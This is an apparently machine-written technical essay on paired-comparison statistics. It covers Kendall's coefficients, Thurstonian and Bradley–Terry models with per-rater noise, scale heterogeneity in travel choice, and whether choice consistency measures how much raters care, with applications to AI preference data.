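In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith used the number of cycles to measure one judge's consistency and proposed a separate coefficient for agreement between judges, as Bradley (1982) recounts in *Paired Comparisons*. Suppose a judge compares n items in every possible pair, and T is the number of sets of three items that form a cycle. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* gives the coefficient of consistency as

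ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max, the largest possible number of cycles, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A judge with no cycles scores 1, and one with as many as possible scores 0.

One of Kendall and Babington Smith's judges was a dog that chose between six foods. It chose apple over meat, meat over the other four foods, and each of those four over apple. It also chose biscuit over pear, pear over cheese, and cheese over biscuit. Its choices formed five cycles out of a possible eight, so ζ is 0.375. Random choices would also produce five cycles on average, because each of the 20 sets of three foods has a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle.

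That doesn't show that the dog chose at random. Four of the five cycles involve its choice of apple over meat, so a single slip could have caused those four. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, proposed looking instead for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. For the dog, that ranking contradicts only two of the 15 choices.

To measure agreement between m judges, let a_ij be the number who prefer item i to item j. The number of ways to choose two of those judges is a_ij(a_ij − 1)/2. Adding this up over every i and j, in both orders, gives S, the number of times that two judges agree on a pair. The coefficient of agreement is

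u = 2S / [m(m − 1)/2 × n(n − 1)/2] − 1.

The expression in brackets is the number of times two judges could have agreed, so u is twice the rate of agreement minus one. Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* gives an example in which eight food critics compare the importance of five restaurant features. Their u is about 0.24, which means two critics agreed 62 percent of the time.

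Kendall's u is 1 if all the judges agree. With m judges, its minimum is −1/(m − 1) if m is even and −1/m if m is odd, according to the University of Tübingen's *Kendall's u coefficient of agreement between judges*. With many judges, an even split on every pair therefore gives a value close to 0.

u depends only on the vote counts, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing who cast which vote. Despite its name, it does not measure agreement in the sense of how many raters lean the same way. As the number of judges grows, u approaches the average of μ² across pairs. With 70 percent on all three pairs, that average is 0.16 both for the two camps and for the identical raters who redraw their rankings. But the average ζ is 1 for the camps and 0.79 for the identical raters.

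The Tübingen page also gives results for schoolchildren's choices between school subjects, where u is 0.19 for the boys and 0.08 for the girls. Perhaps the girls had more varied tastes, or perhaps they were less sure of their preferences. The value of u doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but each child's ζ would provide some evidence.

### Noise without cycles, and cycles without noise

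Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt write that researchers can have much more confidence in measurements from consistent respondents. Consistency is a reasonable check for people who click at random through a long questionnaire. Seven items make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers, of which only 5,040 contain no cycle, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would avoid cycles about once in 400 attempts.

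But noise doesn't always cause cycles. Suppose a rater always prefers a to both b and c, and tosses a coin between b and c. Either result gives a valid ranking, so this rater never produces a cycle even though a third of the votes are random. A rater who adopts a new ranking every morning and follows it all day won't produce a cycle within a day either. With only three items, even a rater who tosses a coin for every pair avoids a cycle 75 percent of the time.

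Cycles can also arise without noise. A rater might pick the more accurate of two answers unless their accuracy scores are within seven points, and then pick the shorter one. Say answer a scores 90 and has 300 words, b scores 85 and has 200 words, and c scores 80 and has 100 words. The rater picks b over a and c over b because they are shorter, but a over c because it is more accurate, and would make the same choices every time. Cycles are evidence of noise only if we assume that each person's lasting preferences form a ranking.

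Most preference data from AI systems can't show cycles. A rater would have to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, whereas an Arena visitor usually sees only two responses. An analyst can turn a Community Alignment rater's choice among four responses into three votes for the winner, but those votes can't form a cycle. Asking raters for a full ranking also rules out cycles.

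### Predicting a repeat that nobody gave

Shirali and colleagues propose a way to estimate V, the variance across people of the reward gap between two responses. The estimate uses two votes from each person, but they don't both have to be on that pair of responses. They need V to correct a method for training language models on votes from people with different preferences.

They first prove that anonymous votes are not enough for any M-estimator. Such an estimator gives each vote a penalty that depends on the pair, the result and the proposed value of V, and then chooses the V with the smallest total penalty. With unlimited votes and a vote share of m, the average penalty on a pair is

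m × (penalty for a win) + (1 − m) × (penalty for a loss).

The raters affect this expression only through m. In population A, every Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85, so V is 0. In population D, half the raters have a gap of 2.20 and the other half have a gap of 0, so V is 1.21. The vote share is 70 percent in both populations, so no choice of penalty can make the estimator correct for both.

Each training example in their solution contains two votes by one person, possibly on different prompts. They train a joint model, J, to predict the probability that the person picks a specified response in both comparisons. With enough data, J approaches the average of p × p′ across people, where p and p′ are a person's probabilities of picking the specified response in the first and second comparisons.

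The next step is to enter the same pair into J twice. This gives J₁, an estimate of the average of p². Entering the pair once as it is and once with the responses swapped gives J₂, an estimate of the average of p(1 − p). Adding the two gives the average of p, so

Var(p) = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

In population C, where 80 percent of raters have a choice probability of 0.8 and the rest have a probability of 0.3, J₁ should be 0.53 and J₂ should be 0.17. Their sum is the vote share, 0.7. Subtracting the square of the vote share, 0.49, from J₁ gives the correct variance of 0.04, and multiplying that by four gives the τ of 0.16 found earlier.

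To get from Var(p) to V, Shirali and colleagues divide Var(p) by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average reward gap. This treats the curve as a straight line near the average, which works best when people's gaps are similar. For population C, the formula gives 0.98, compared with a true V of 0.80. The error can be much larger when raters fall into opposing camps with firm preferences. If 70 percent of raters pick the first item 99.9 percent of the time and the others pick it 0.1 percent of the time, the formula gives 67 when the true value is 40. An analyst who only needs τ can stop at Var(p) and avoid this error.

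A more basic difficulty is that J's training data may contain no case of the same person answering the same pair twice. J₁ is then a prediction about a repeat that nobody gave, based on how people voted on other pairs. This can work when people's differences follow a pattern. In one of the paper's simulations, three types of user have rewards that change gradually across 40 prompts and 40 responses, so a model can learn what a type prefers on one pair from its votes on similar pairs.

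Votes on different pairs can't distinguish a rater's quirks about a single pair from momentary noise. Suppose a general taste for long answers contributes 0.16 to τ on some pair, and quirks that affect only that pair contribute another 0.30. If the same raters judged that pair twice, their votes would give a τ of 0.46. Without such repeats, a model that generalizes smoothly from votes on different pairs will give about 0.16. A model that generalizes badly could give almost anything, because the training data do not test its predictions for identical pairs. Including some repeats in the data would fix this, at least for the pairs that people judged twice and others like them.

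### Utilities and pair-specific error

Psychometricians use linked votes more explicitly in studies where every rater judges every pair from a small set of items. If each rater has one fixed utility per item, as in one reading of Thurstone's model, each rater's votes always follow a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone’s Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, point out that this gives every cycle a probability of zero. A single rater whose votes form a cycle would therefore refute the model.

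In 1987, Takane solved the problem by adding an error to each comparison. In the resulting Thurstone–Takane model, a rater who compares items i and k picks i if

t_i − t_k + e_ik > 0.

The utilities t_i and t_k vary between raters and may be correlated, but they stay the same across all of one rater's comparisons. The error e_ik is specific to one rater's judgment of one pair and is independent of everything else. All these quantities are normally distributed.

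The model can separate the two parts because a rater's utility gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, while errors have no such constraint. Suppose three items have the same average utility, and each gap has variance G across raters. The variance of the a–c gap is then 2G plus twice the covariance of the a–b and b–c gaps. Since this must equal G, that covariance is −G/2. The a–b and a–c gaps therefore have a covariance of G − G/2 = G/2, and a correlation of one half.

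Now add an error with variance W to each comparison. The covariance stays at G/2, because errors on different pairs are unrelated, but the variance of each comparison rises to G + W. The correlation falls to

(G/2) / (G + W).

Analysts can't observe this correlation directly, but under a normal distribution they can work it out from how often votes on the two pairs go together. The estimate is called a tetrachoric correlation. A value of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would mean that error makes up half the variance. The same error also determines how many raters produce cycles:

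| Error's share of the variance | Correlation between a–b and a–c | Raters for whom a wins both or loses both | Raters with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 67% | 0% |
| Half | 0.25 | 58% | 13% |
| All | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Every pair splits evenly in all three rows, so anonymous votes would look the same.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted the model to the choices of 294 Spanish students, who said which car they would rather buy in each of the 21 pairs of seven compact cars. A version with correlated utilities and the same error variance for every pair fitted well, but one with uncorrelated utilities did not. The estimated error variance was 0.29, on a scale where the utilities of the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.

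The error variance of 0.29 can't be interpreted without that scale, because choices don't reveal the unit of utility. But error's share of the variance on a pair doesn't depend on the scale. The utility gap between the Citroën and the Volkswagen has a variance of 2, so error accounts for 0.29/2.29, or about 13 percent, of the variance on that pair. Across the 21 pairs, the estimates imply shares from 7 to 19 percent.

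Most of the variation in the students' choices thus came from preferences that carried over from one pair to another. The remaining error could be momentary wavering or quirks, such as a student always rejecting one car when it appears beside a particular rival. Because each student judged each pair only once, the data can't distinguish the two. For the Peugeot 106 and the Volkswagen Polo, which split the votes almost evenly, the estimates imply that about 84 percent of students would repeat their answer if all the error were wavering, and 100 percent would if it were all quirks. Both figures assume that the students' utilities would not have changed by the time of the repeat.

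The model needs few raters if errors have the same variance on every pair. In *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, Maydeu-Olivares ran simulations with seven items and found that 100 raters were enough, with estimates off by no more than 2 percent on average. When he estimated a separate error variance for each pair, those estimates were 6 to 28 percent too high on average with 500 raters, and he recommended 1,000. The car study found no sign that error variance differed between pairs, but with 294 students it could easily have missed moderate differences.

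The model also assumes that all raters have errors of the same size, which looks doubtful. In *Intransitivity on Paired-Comparisons Instruments*, Hendel found that the number of cycles depended on the respondent, although it also differed between sets of items. In *Paired comparisons intransitivity*, Hendel gave school students the same questionnaire twice, two years apart, about what they wanted from work. The correlation between a student's two cycle scores was 0.34 for the 235 students who started in eighth grade and 0.44 for the 175 who started in tenth. Some people seem to be consistently more prone to cycles than others, whether because their judgments are noisier or because their preferences do not form a ranking.

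## What can a model with a separate noise level for each rater identify?

A rater can look nearly indifferent because the utility gap is small or because the random error is large. The Thurstone–Takane model gives all raters the same noise level, but several newer models estimate one for each rater. Their other assumptions determine what these newer models can identify.

### Splitting the variance on one pair

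Suppose raters' utility gaps on a pair follow a normal distribution with mean M and variance B, where B measures how much raters differ from one another. Each time a rater votes, their judgment is their gap plus a fresh normal error with variance W, where W measures how much a single rater's judgment varies from vote to vote. The rater picks the first item if the judgment is above zero.

Across the population, judgments have mean M and variance B + W, so the vote share is

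Φ(M / √(B + W)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A 70 percent vote share means that M is 0.524 times the combined standard deviation. It doesn't reveal how the variance divides into B and W. If B is zero, everyone leans toward the first item. If W is zero, only 70 percent do.

Thurstone's Case V, the simplest version of his model, gives all the items' utilities the same variance, which can represent differences within one person or between people. In Thurstone's own single-observer case, all of the variance is within one person. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted Case V to 57 psychology students' rankings of four career areas. Their ranking model has no error term, so all of the variance is between students. They set this variance to 1 because the data can't identify it.

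Analysts often use Case V for both variation between raters and variation within each rater. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, write that observers of image quality differ from one another and also change their opinions when they repeat an experiment. Case V covers both with one normal distribution. Their software sets the unit so that a 75 percent vote share is a distance of 1, which makes a 70 percent share a distance of 0.78. The software takes a separate table of votes from each observer, but the scores depend only on the totals over all observers and repetitions, so a repeated vote from one observer counts the same as a vote from a new observer.

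### The ratio that repeats reveal

A rater's judgments on two occasions share the same utility gap but have separate errors. Their covariance is B and each has variance B + W, so their correlation is

ρ = B / (B + W).

The analyst sees only votes, but can work out ρ from the vote share and the reversal rate. When the votes split evenly, ρ = cos(π × reversal rate), so ρ is 0.5 if a third of raters change their answer. Other vote shares require a numerical calculation.

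Take the earlier example in which 70 percent of votes go to the first item and 32 percent of raters change their answer. Half of those who change, 16 percent of all raters, switch away from the first item, so 54 percent pick it both times. That happens when ρ is about 0.386. The share of raters with a positive utility gap is then

Φ(M / √B) = Φ(0.524 / √0.386) = Φ(0.844),

or about 80 percent. The true-and-error model, in which every rater has the same error rate, gave 83 percent from the same figures. The two models also give similar answers at other reversal rates, always with a 70 percent vote share:

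| Raters who change their answer | B/(B + W) | Leaning toward the first item, normal model | Leaning toward the first item, true-and-error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.08 | 97% | 95% |
| 32% | 0.39 | 80% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 73% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 71% | 72% |
| 0% | 1 | 70% | 70% |

The models differ more in what they imply about individual raters. At a reversal rate of 32 percent, the true-and-error model has only two kinds of rater, who choose the first item with probability 0.8 or 0.2. In the normal model, strength in noise units has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.79, so about two thirds of raters choose the first item with a probability between 0.45 and 0.93. A third vote from each rater would help to choose between the models, because the first item would get exactly two of the three votes from 30 percent of raters under the normal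 model and 34 percent under the true-and-error model.

The models' similar estimates of agreement offer only limited reassurance, because each model assumes a simple shape for the population. Without such an assumption, a 70 percent vote share and a 32 percent reversal rate are compatible with anywhere from 44 to 100 percent of raters leaning toward the first item.

The ratio ρ also differs from the share of the variance in votes that comes from lasting disagreement. In this example, τ is 0.20 and the total variance is 0.84, so that share is 24 percent, while ρ is 39 percent. The share is lower because a vote records only the direction of a judgment, and the directions of two judgments are less closely correlated than the judgments themselves.

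### Unequal noise on one pair

If noise can differ between raters, repeated votes on a single pair no longer identify how much the raters' utilities differ. Suppose that all raters have the same utility gap between the two items. For 44 percent of them, the noise is small, and they pick the first item 95 percent of the time. For the other 56 percent, the noise is so large that they pick each item about half the time. The vote share is again 70 percent and the reversal rate 32 percent. The normal model would attribute 39 percent of the variance to differences in utility between raters, although there are none.

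To tell noisy raters from raters with small gaps, the analyst needs votes on other pairs and some assumption that connects them. A common assumption is that all raters have the same item scores.

### What shared scores make possible

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each rater a precision, γ, which is the reciprocal of the noise size. The probability that a rater picks the first item of a pair is

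p = F(γd),

where d is the gap between the two items' scores. The gap is the same for everyone, and only γ differs between raters.

Suppose F is logistic, as in Bradley–Terry, and one rater picks the first item of a pair 70 percent of the time while another picks it 84.5 percent of the time. Their log odds are 0.85 and 1.69. Because d is the same for both raters, the second must be twice as precise.

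The votes don't fix the absolute scale of the precisions, since doubling every γ and halving every score gap would leave all the probabilities unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves that with logistic noise and positive precisions, this common scale is the only thing about the precisions that the votes leave undetermined. The theorem requires at least two items with different scores, because if all the items were equally good, every vote would have a 50% chance of going either way, whatever the rater's precision. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention. Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the precisions sum to zero, while *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests an average precision of 1. *Who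 can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only one judge, the noise level merges into the item scores.

These models are attractive partly because they don't need a rater to judge the same pair twice. They estimate each rater's precision from votes on many different pairs. A vote against the shared ranking lowers the estimate, especially if the two items are far apart.

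An older model, CrowdBT, instead represents unreliability by giving each rater a probability η of agreeing with the true preference, which itself follows Bradley–Terry (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013, *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*). A rater with η = 1 is an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater, and one with η = 0.5 votes at random.

Low precision and CrowdBT's η can produce similar error rates on hard pairs but different ones on easy pairs. Suppose a fully reliable rater would pick the better item 90 percent of the time. A rater with half that precision would pick it 75 percent of the time, and a CrowdBT rater with η = 0.8 would pick it 74 percent of the time. On an easier pair, where the reliable rater would be right 99 percent of the time, the low-precision rater would be right 91 percent of the time and the CrowdBT rater 79 percent. Low precision matters less when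 the difference between the items is large, while CrowdBT fits a rater who sometimes answers without looking at them.

If raters share the same scores, estimating each rater's precision can improve the ranking. Jin and colleagues simulated three precise raters and six imprecise ones who compared 20 items. With the largest difference in precision and the most data, the ranking from their model had a correlation of 0.96 with the true one, compared with 0.88 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. When all nine raters were equally precise, both methods had a correlation of 0.93. Xie and colleagues prove that modeling differences in precision gives more efficient estimates of the scores, assuming that the model with shared scores is correct.

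### How dissent becomes noise

A model with shared scores cannot represent two raters who want different things, so it treats any lasting disagreement as a difference in reliability.

Suppose 70 raters always choose the longer answer and 30 always choose the shorter one. The model will give longer answers higher scores. For a rater who prefers short answers, any positive precision γ makes their votes less probable than random choice would, so the best estimate of γ is zero. The model therefore treats 30 perfectly consistent raters as if they chose at random, and their votes no longer affect the scores.

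Jin and colleagues also allow negative precisions. The 30 raters would then get large negative values, which the paper interprets as a sign of accurate but "adversarial" users who try to reverse the true ranking. In CrowdBT, the 30 raters' η would be close to zero, the value for annotators who are malicious or poorly informed. Chen and colleagues say CrowdBT has the advantage of automatically correcting such votes by reversing them. In this example, 30 people's votes for short answers would become evidence that long answers are better.

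The votes also don't determine which camp is adversarial. Jin and colleagues note that reversing the sign of every score and every precision fits the data equally well. Their algorithm starts with every precision at 1, on the assumption that most raters are trustworthy. If the camps were equal in size, neither would be a majority, so this assumption could not settle which one is adversarial.

Partial dissent is harder to detect. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs with equal score gaps, following the shared ranking on six and going against it on four. The best-fitting model gives this rater a 60 percent chance of following the ranking on each pair, so it predicts the same answer to a repeated question only 52 percent of the time. A person with settled but unusual tastes would give the same answer nearly every time. Repeating a few questions for the raters with the lowest estimated precision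 would therefore be a good test of whether they are careless or merely disagree.

Cycles in a rater's preferences can also help distinguish inconsistency from disagreement, because they depend only on that rater's own votes. Qian and colleagues fitted a model with shared scores to probabilities from several AI judges. The estimated noise levels correlated strongly with how often each judge's preferences formed cycles, so low precision probably did reflect inconsistency in their data. Low precision with hardly any cycles would suggest real disagreement.

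The developers of these models mostly apply them to questions that have a correct answer. Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers which of two countries had more people, and explained that they preferred this question to film rankings because those depend on personal taste. Xie and colleagues say that couriers disagree about how hard a delivery route is because their expertise differs, not because of subjective preference. That explanation is plausible for routes and for AI responses that contain a checkable error, but much less plausible for disagreements about whether a chatbot should be blunt.

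Even when one answer is better, precision measures agreement with the other judges as well as accuracy. Xu and colleagues estimated precisions from 0.05 to 3.5 in a pool of eight AI judges. They caution that these values are relative to the ranking the model learned and don't measure correctness. Weighting by precision still helped in their analysis of older Chatbot Arena data, where applying it to ten AI judges raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. But the model assumes that judges make independent errors. If most judges favored long answers regardless of quality, a judge without that bias would look noisy.

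Inspecting a rater's votes can prevent some of these mistakes. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example in which a statistical test for unusual raters flagged one of 18 observers. They kept this observer's data after finding that the observer had a different opinion of three video-processing methods but otherwise voted much like the others.

### When each rater has their own scores

If raters can have different scores as well as different noise, their noise levels are no longer identifiable, even relative to one another. For example, a rater with utility gaps of 2 and 1 on two pairs and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 would vote with the same probabilities if both gaps and the standard deviation were halved, because votes depend only on gaps divided by noise. The probability of any pattern of repeats and cycles would also stay the same.

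We can make this change for each rater separately, using a different factor for each. An analyst could therefore set every rater's noise to 1 and rescale the utilities to match without changing the fit.

This rescaling divides each gap by a positive number, which doesn't change the gap's sign, so agreement is still identifiable with enough repeats from each rater. If we assume that a rater has the same noise on every pair, the relative sizes of that rater's gaps are identifiable too. For instance, we can tell that one gap is twice another.

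The relative sizes of a rater's utility gaps also reveal some differences between people. Suppose two more raters join the one above. Their gaps divided by noise are 1 and 0.5 for the second rater, and 1 and 2 for the third. The second rater could have half the first rater's utility gaps or twice the noise. The third rater has different priorities from the first, so a difference in noise alone can't explain their results.

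### An attempt to separate the two in travel choices

Economists who study travel and shopping have argued over this problem under the name "scale heterogeneity", where scale means precision. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that when precision differs between people, all of a person's estimated weights are larger or smaller together. Some researchers took this pattern as a way to measure differences in noise.

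But tastes can produce the same pattern. In an example from Hess and Train, people choose among energy-efficient appliances that come with rebates or cheap loans. Buyers who respond to one incentive may tend to respond to the other, which would raise the correlation between the weights people place on the two. Some buyers may dislike borrowing and want only the rebate, which would lower it. Differences in precision would also raise it. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.3, it is the net result of all three influences, and the researcher can't tell from the choices how much each contributes.

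In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose use Danish data to demonstrate the problem. About 2,200 people made up to eight choices each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The first model gave everyone the same weights and the same precision. Letting only precision vary from person to person raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 1,121 points for one extra parameter.

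The large improvement in fit could reflect differences in taste as well as in noise, because varying precision was the model's only way to represent differences between travelers. The estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from about 38 kroner to under 9. When Hess and Rose instead let the weights for time and cost vary, with a correlation between them, the fit improved by a further 931 points.

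They then compared three models in which the weights, and precision where it varied, had lognormal distributions. The product of two independent lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so the models are different descriptions of the same distribution of choices:

| What varies between travelers | Log-likelihood | Spread of precision (standard deviation of its logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated weights, and precision | −9,326.45 | 1.86 |
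| Correlated weights only | −9,326.70 | 0 |
| Correlated weights, and precision | −9,323.86 | 0.12 |

The fits are almost identical, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences to simulation error. In the first model, a traveler one standard deviation above the median is more than six times as precise as the median traveler, while in the second everyone is equally precise. We can't tell from the data which description is right. Other distributions can make one version fit better, but Hess and Rose argue that the improvement may come only from a more flexible shape.

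This doesn't conflict with the result that repeats identify B/(B + W), because that calculation assumed that W was the same for everyone. Noise in travel models also means something broader than wavering. Hess and Train define it as the influence of everything outside the model. A traveler who always chooses the more scenic route would look noisy in a model that contains only time and cost, even though their answers would never change on a repeat.

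### Check questions as anchors

To compare noise between raters, the collector needs outside information about utilities or noise. For example, the collector could ask a check question on which every rater has the same known utility gap. Any difference in how reliably raters answer it would then come from a difference in noise.

Suppose two raters each pick the first item of a pair 69 percent of the time, which is a strength of 0.5 in noise units. On a check question, the first rater picks the better item 84 percent of the time and the second 98 percent of the time, so their strengths are 1 and 2. If the check question has a utility gap of 1 for both, their noise levels are 1 and 0.5. Their utility gaps on the original pair are therefore 0.5 and 0.25, even though they pick the first item equally often.

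The conclusion depends on the check question having the same gap for both raters. If the second rater cares more about the quality that makes one item better, their gap on the check question could be 2. Both raters would then have a noise level of 1 and equal gaps on the original pair. Knowing the right answer to a check question fixes the direction of the gap but not its size. The conclusion also depends on each rater's noise being the same on both questions, but someone who reliably spots factual errors may still waver over tone.

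The choice of check questions can add another assumption about agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest using expert answers or, if there are no experts, pairs judged by more than ten annotators, at least 90 percent of whom agree. This is sensible for questions of fact, but on questions of taste a firm minority of 8 percent would fail the check every time, and the collector would count its members as unreliable.

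Check questions also need to be hard enough that raters sometimes get them wrong. A rater with a strength of 2 has a 63 percent chance of answering all 20 correctly, in which case an analyst would estimate the noise as zero. With a strength of 1, the expected score is 84 percent, with a standard error of 8 points. Scores one standard error below and above that correspond to strengths of 0.7 and 1.4, so even 20 check questions leave a single rater's noise uncertain by about a factor of two. Estimates for large groups of raters would be more precise.

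Hess and Rose recommend explaining differences in scale through measured characteristics of people or of the choice situation, or adding other measurements that bear on scale. They warn that such estimates may still reflect something other than scale. A collector could, for example, randomly give raters less time on some pairs. If hurrying adds noise without changing what people want, it should shrink all of a rater's strengths by the same factor. That factor would show how much noisier the rater becomes under time pressure, but not whether one rater is noisier than another to begin with.

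*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about bias in AI judges. It argues that correcting for a judge's bias using comparisons alone is not really estimation, because the result depends on an assumption the analyst brings to the data. It recommends trusted anchors, or a paired design that makes bias and quality separately estimable. For noise, such an anchor would be a question on which the analyst has independent evidence that raters' utility gaps are equal. This evidence is easier to find when raters compare the weight of two coins than when they compare the quality of two answers.

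## Does consistent choice show how much a person cares?

Suppose a collector has asked every rater about the same pair of answers often enough to know each rater's choice probability. One rater picks answer A 95 percent of the time, and another picks answer B 70 percent of the time. If consistent choice shows how much a person cares, a developer who can serve only one answer to both should give the first rater's preference more weight.

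### Measuring by mistakes

Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, measured sensations by how reliably people tell them apart. If people pick the heavier of two weights 75 percent of the time, and do equally well with another two, the two differences should feel the same size. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, apply this idea to preferences. They write P(a, b) for the probability that a person picks a over b, and look for utilities u such that

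P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

If a rater's noise is the same size on every pair, a larger utility gap always means fewer mistakes. A person who picks a over b 80 percent of the time and c over d 60 percent of the time would then have a larger utility gap between a and b than between c and d.

An observer who sees only choices needs to know when such utilities exist. Gerard Debreu, the economist behind the red bus example, answered this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report his result, three conditions are enough:

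- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This is the quadruple condition.
- If the person picks b over a 60 percent of the time and c over a 80 percent of the time, then for every percentage in between there is an item that the person picks over a exactly that often.
- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The quadruple condition comes from rearranging an inequality, since u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is the same as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The person above would violate it if they picked a over c 55 percent of the time but b over d 75 percent.

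The second condition requires a rich supply of items because the order of choice percentages among only a few leaves a wide range of possible utilities. Suppose a rater picks a over c 90 percent of the time, a over b 80 percent and b over c 70 percent. If u(a) is 1 and u(c) is 0, we can infer from the order of these percentages only that u(b) is between 0 and 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate of about 0.38, but that precision comes from assuming a logistic curve.

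When all the conditions hold, the choices determine u except for its zero point and unit, so it is what economists call a cardinal utility. But Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that this depends on having decided to measure in differences. If three answers have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the steps between them are equal. Replacing each u with e^u gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The ratios of these numbers order the choice probabilities just as the differences did, but the second step is now 2.7 times as large as the first.

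### Always and never

Davidson and Marschak treat two utility gaps as equal when a person chooses one option over the other equally often in both cases. They show that this rule needs an exception for choices a person makes always or never. A person always takes six cents over five and always takes a large sum over nothing, so the rule would make the two utility gaps equal, which they call absurd. Psychophysicists traditionally made the same exception for differences that people notice always or never. Davidson and Marschak therefore assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, although they admit that real people violate this assumption.

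Probabilities just below 1 cause nearly as much trouble. Under Bradley–Terry, a score gap of 5 produces one reversal in about 150 votes, and a gap of 10 produces one in about 22,000. A rater who picks the same item in all 20 repeats could have a gap of 2, 10 or 1,000. Occasional mistakes would also hide differences between large gaps, since someone who hits the wrong button once in 100 votes can't be more than 99 percent consistent, however much they care.

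In population B, the firm one, every rater is at this extreme. Suppose each of the 700 people who prefer the first item would pay 10 cents to get it, and each of the 300 others would pay $5 to avoid it. The majority's preferences are worth $70 in total and the minority's $1,500. Swapping the two amounts would not change any vote or any repeat.

### Wavering when much is at stake

A person who always takes two dollars over one has only a dollar at stake. The same person may waver between two treatments for a serious illness, one with better odds of recovery and the other with milder side effects. A defender of Fechner could reply that the wavering shows that the treatments are about equally good for this person, so picking the wrong one makes little difference, however serious the illness.

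People sometimes waver between two options because they care little about the difference, but they also waver because the comparison is hard. Suppose that on long reflection a patient would value one treatment at $10,000 more than another, but their impression of the difference on any given day has a random error with a standard deviation of $40,000. They will pick the better treatment only 60 percent of the time. Choosing between one dollar and two is much easier, although the gap is ten thousand times smaller.

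The statistician Leonard Savage found a related problem, which Baccelli and Mongin recount. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favoring the pony, and between the pony and a fancy bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle. But he takes the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he picks the option he slightly favors 55 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that he will choose the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one only 60 percent of the time.

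Even the weaker claim that choice probabilities rank the gaps in utility by size is false. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the ordinary bicycle, the pony and the fancy bicycle would fit it, but adding a third bicycle, midway in quality, can make it fail. Suppose the boy almost always chooses the middle bicycle over the ordinary one, and the fancy bicycle over the middle one. He chooses the middle bicycle over the ordinary one more reliably than he chooses the pony over it, so the middle bicycle would need a higher utility than the pony. But he also rejects the middle bicycle for the fancy one more reliably than he rejects the pony for it, so the pony would need the higher utility. No set of utilities satisfies both requirements. How noisy the boy's choices are depends on the pair, because two bicycles are easier to compare than a bicycle and a pony.

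Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice probabilities do not represent differences in preference. They argue that theorems like Debreu's start from conditions on choices, none of which concerns how much more a person prefers one thing to another. They also find it strange to attribute an ordering of preference differences to people who either have no stable preferences or make mistakes in acting on them. That second argument seems too strong. Someone who sometimes presses the wrong button can still care more about one choice than another, and among similar items, fewer mistakes may well be a sign of caring more. How often a person chooses one item over another is then evidence of how much more they prefer it, but how good that evidence is depends on how much the noise varies.

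### Two people, two units

Comparing how much two people care requires an assumption about their relative noise, even if each person's noise is the same on every pair. In the opening example, the rater who picks A 95 percent of the time has a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.94, and the one who picks B 70 percent of the time has a gap of 0.85. If their noise is equal, A gives the larger total utility. If the second rater's noise is four times as large, that rater's gap is 3.39 in the first rater's units, and B gives the larger total. We can't tell from the votes which is true, because they don't reveal the size of either rater's noise.

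A developer could treat everyone's choices as equally noisy, but this would give more weight to people who decide easily. Raters who are tired or reading in a second language would count for less than others with the same preferences.

### What stated strength adds

Data collectors can also ask raters how strong their preferences are. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters choose a response and grade the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested whether these grades predict other raters' choices.

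They took pairs with at least three judgments and hid one rater's judgment at a time. If all the remaining raters preferred the same response, they averaged those raters' grades and checked whether the hidden rater preferred it too. In the part of the data that they set aside for development, this gave 7,165 hidden votes:

| Average strength from the other raters | Hidden votes | Hidden rater preferred the same response |
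|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

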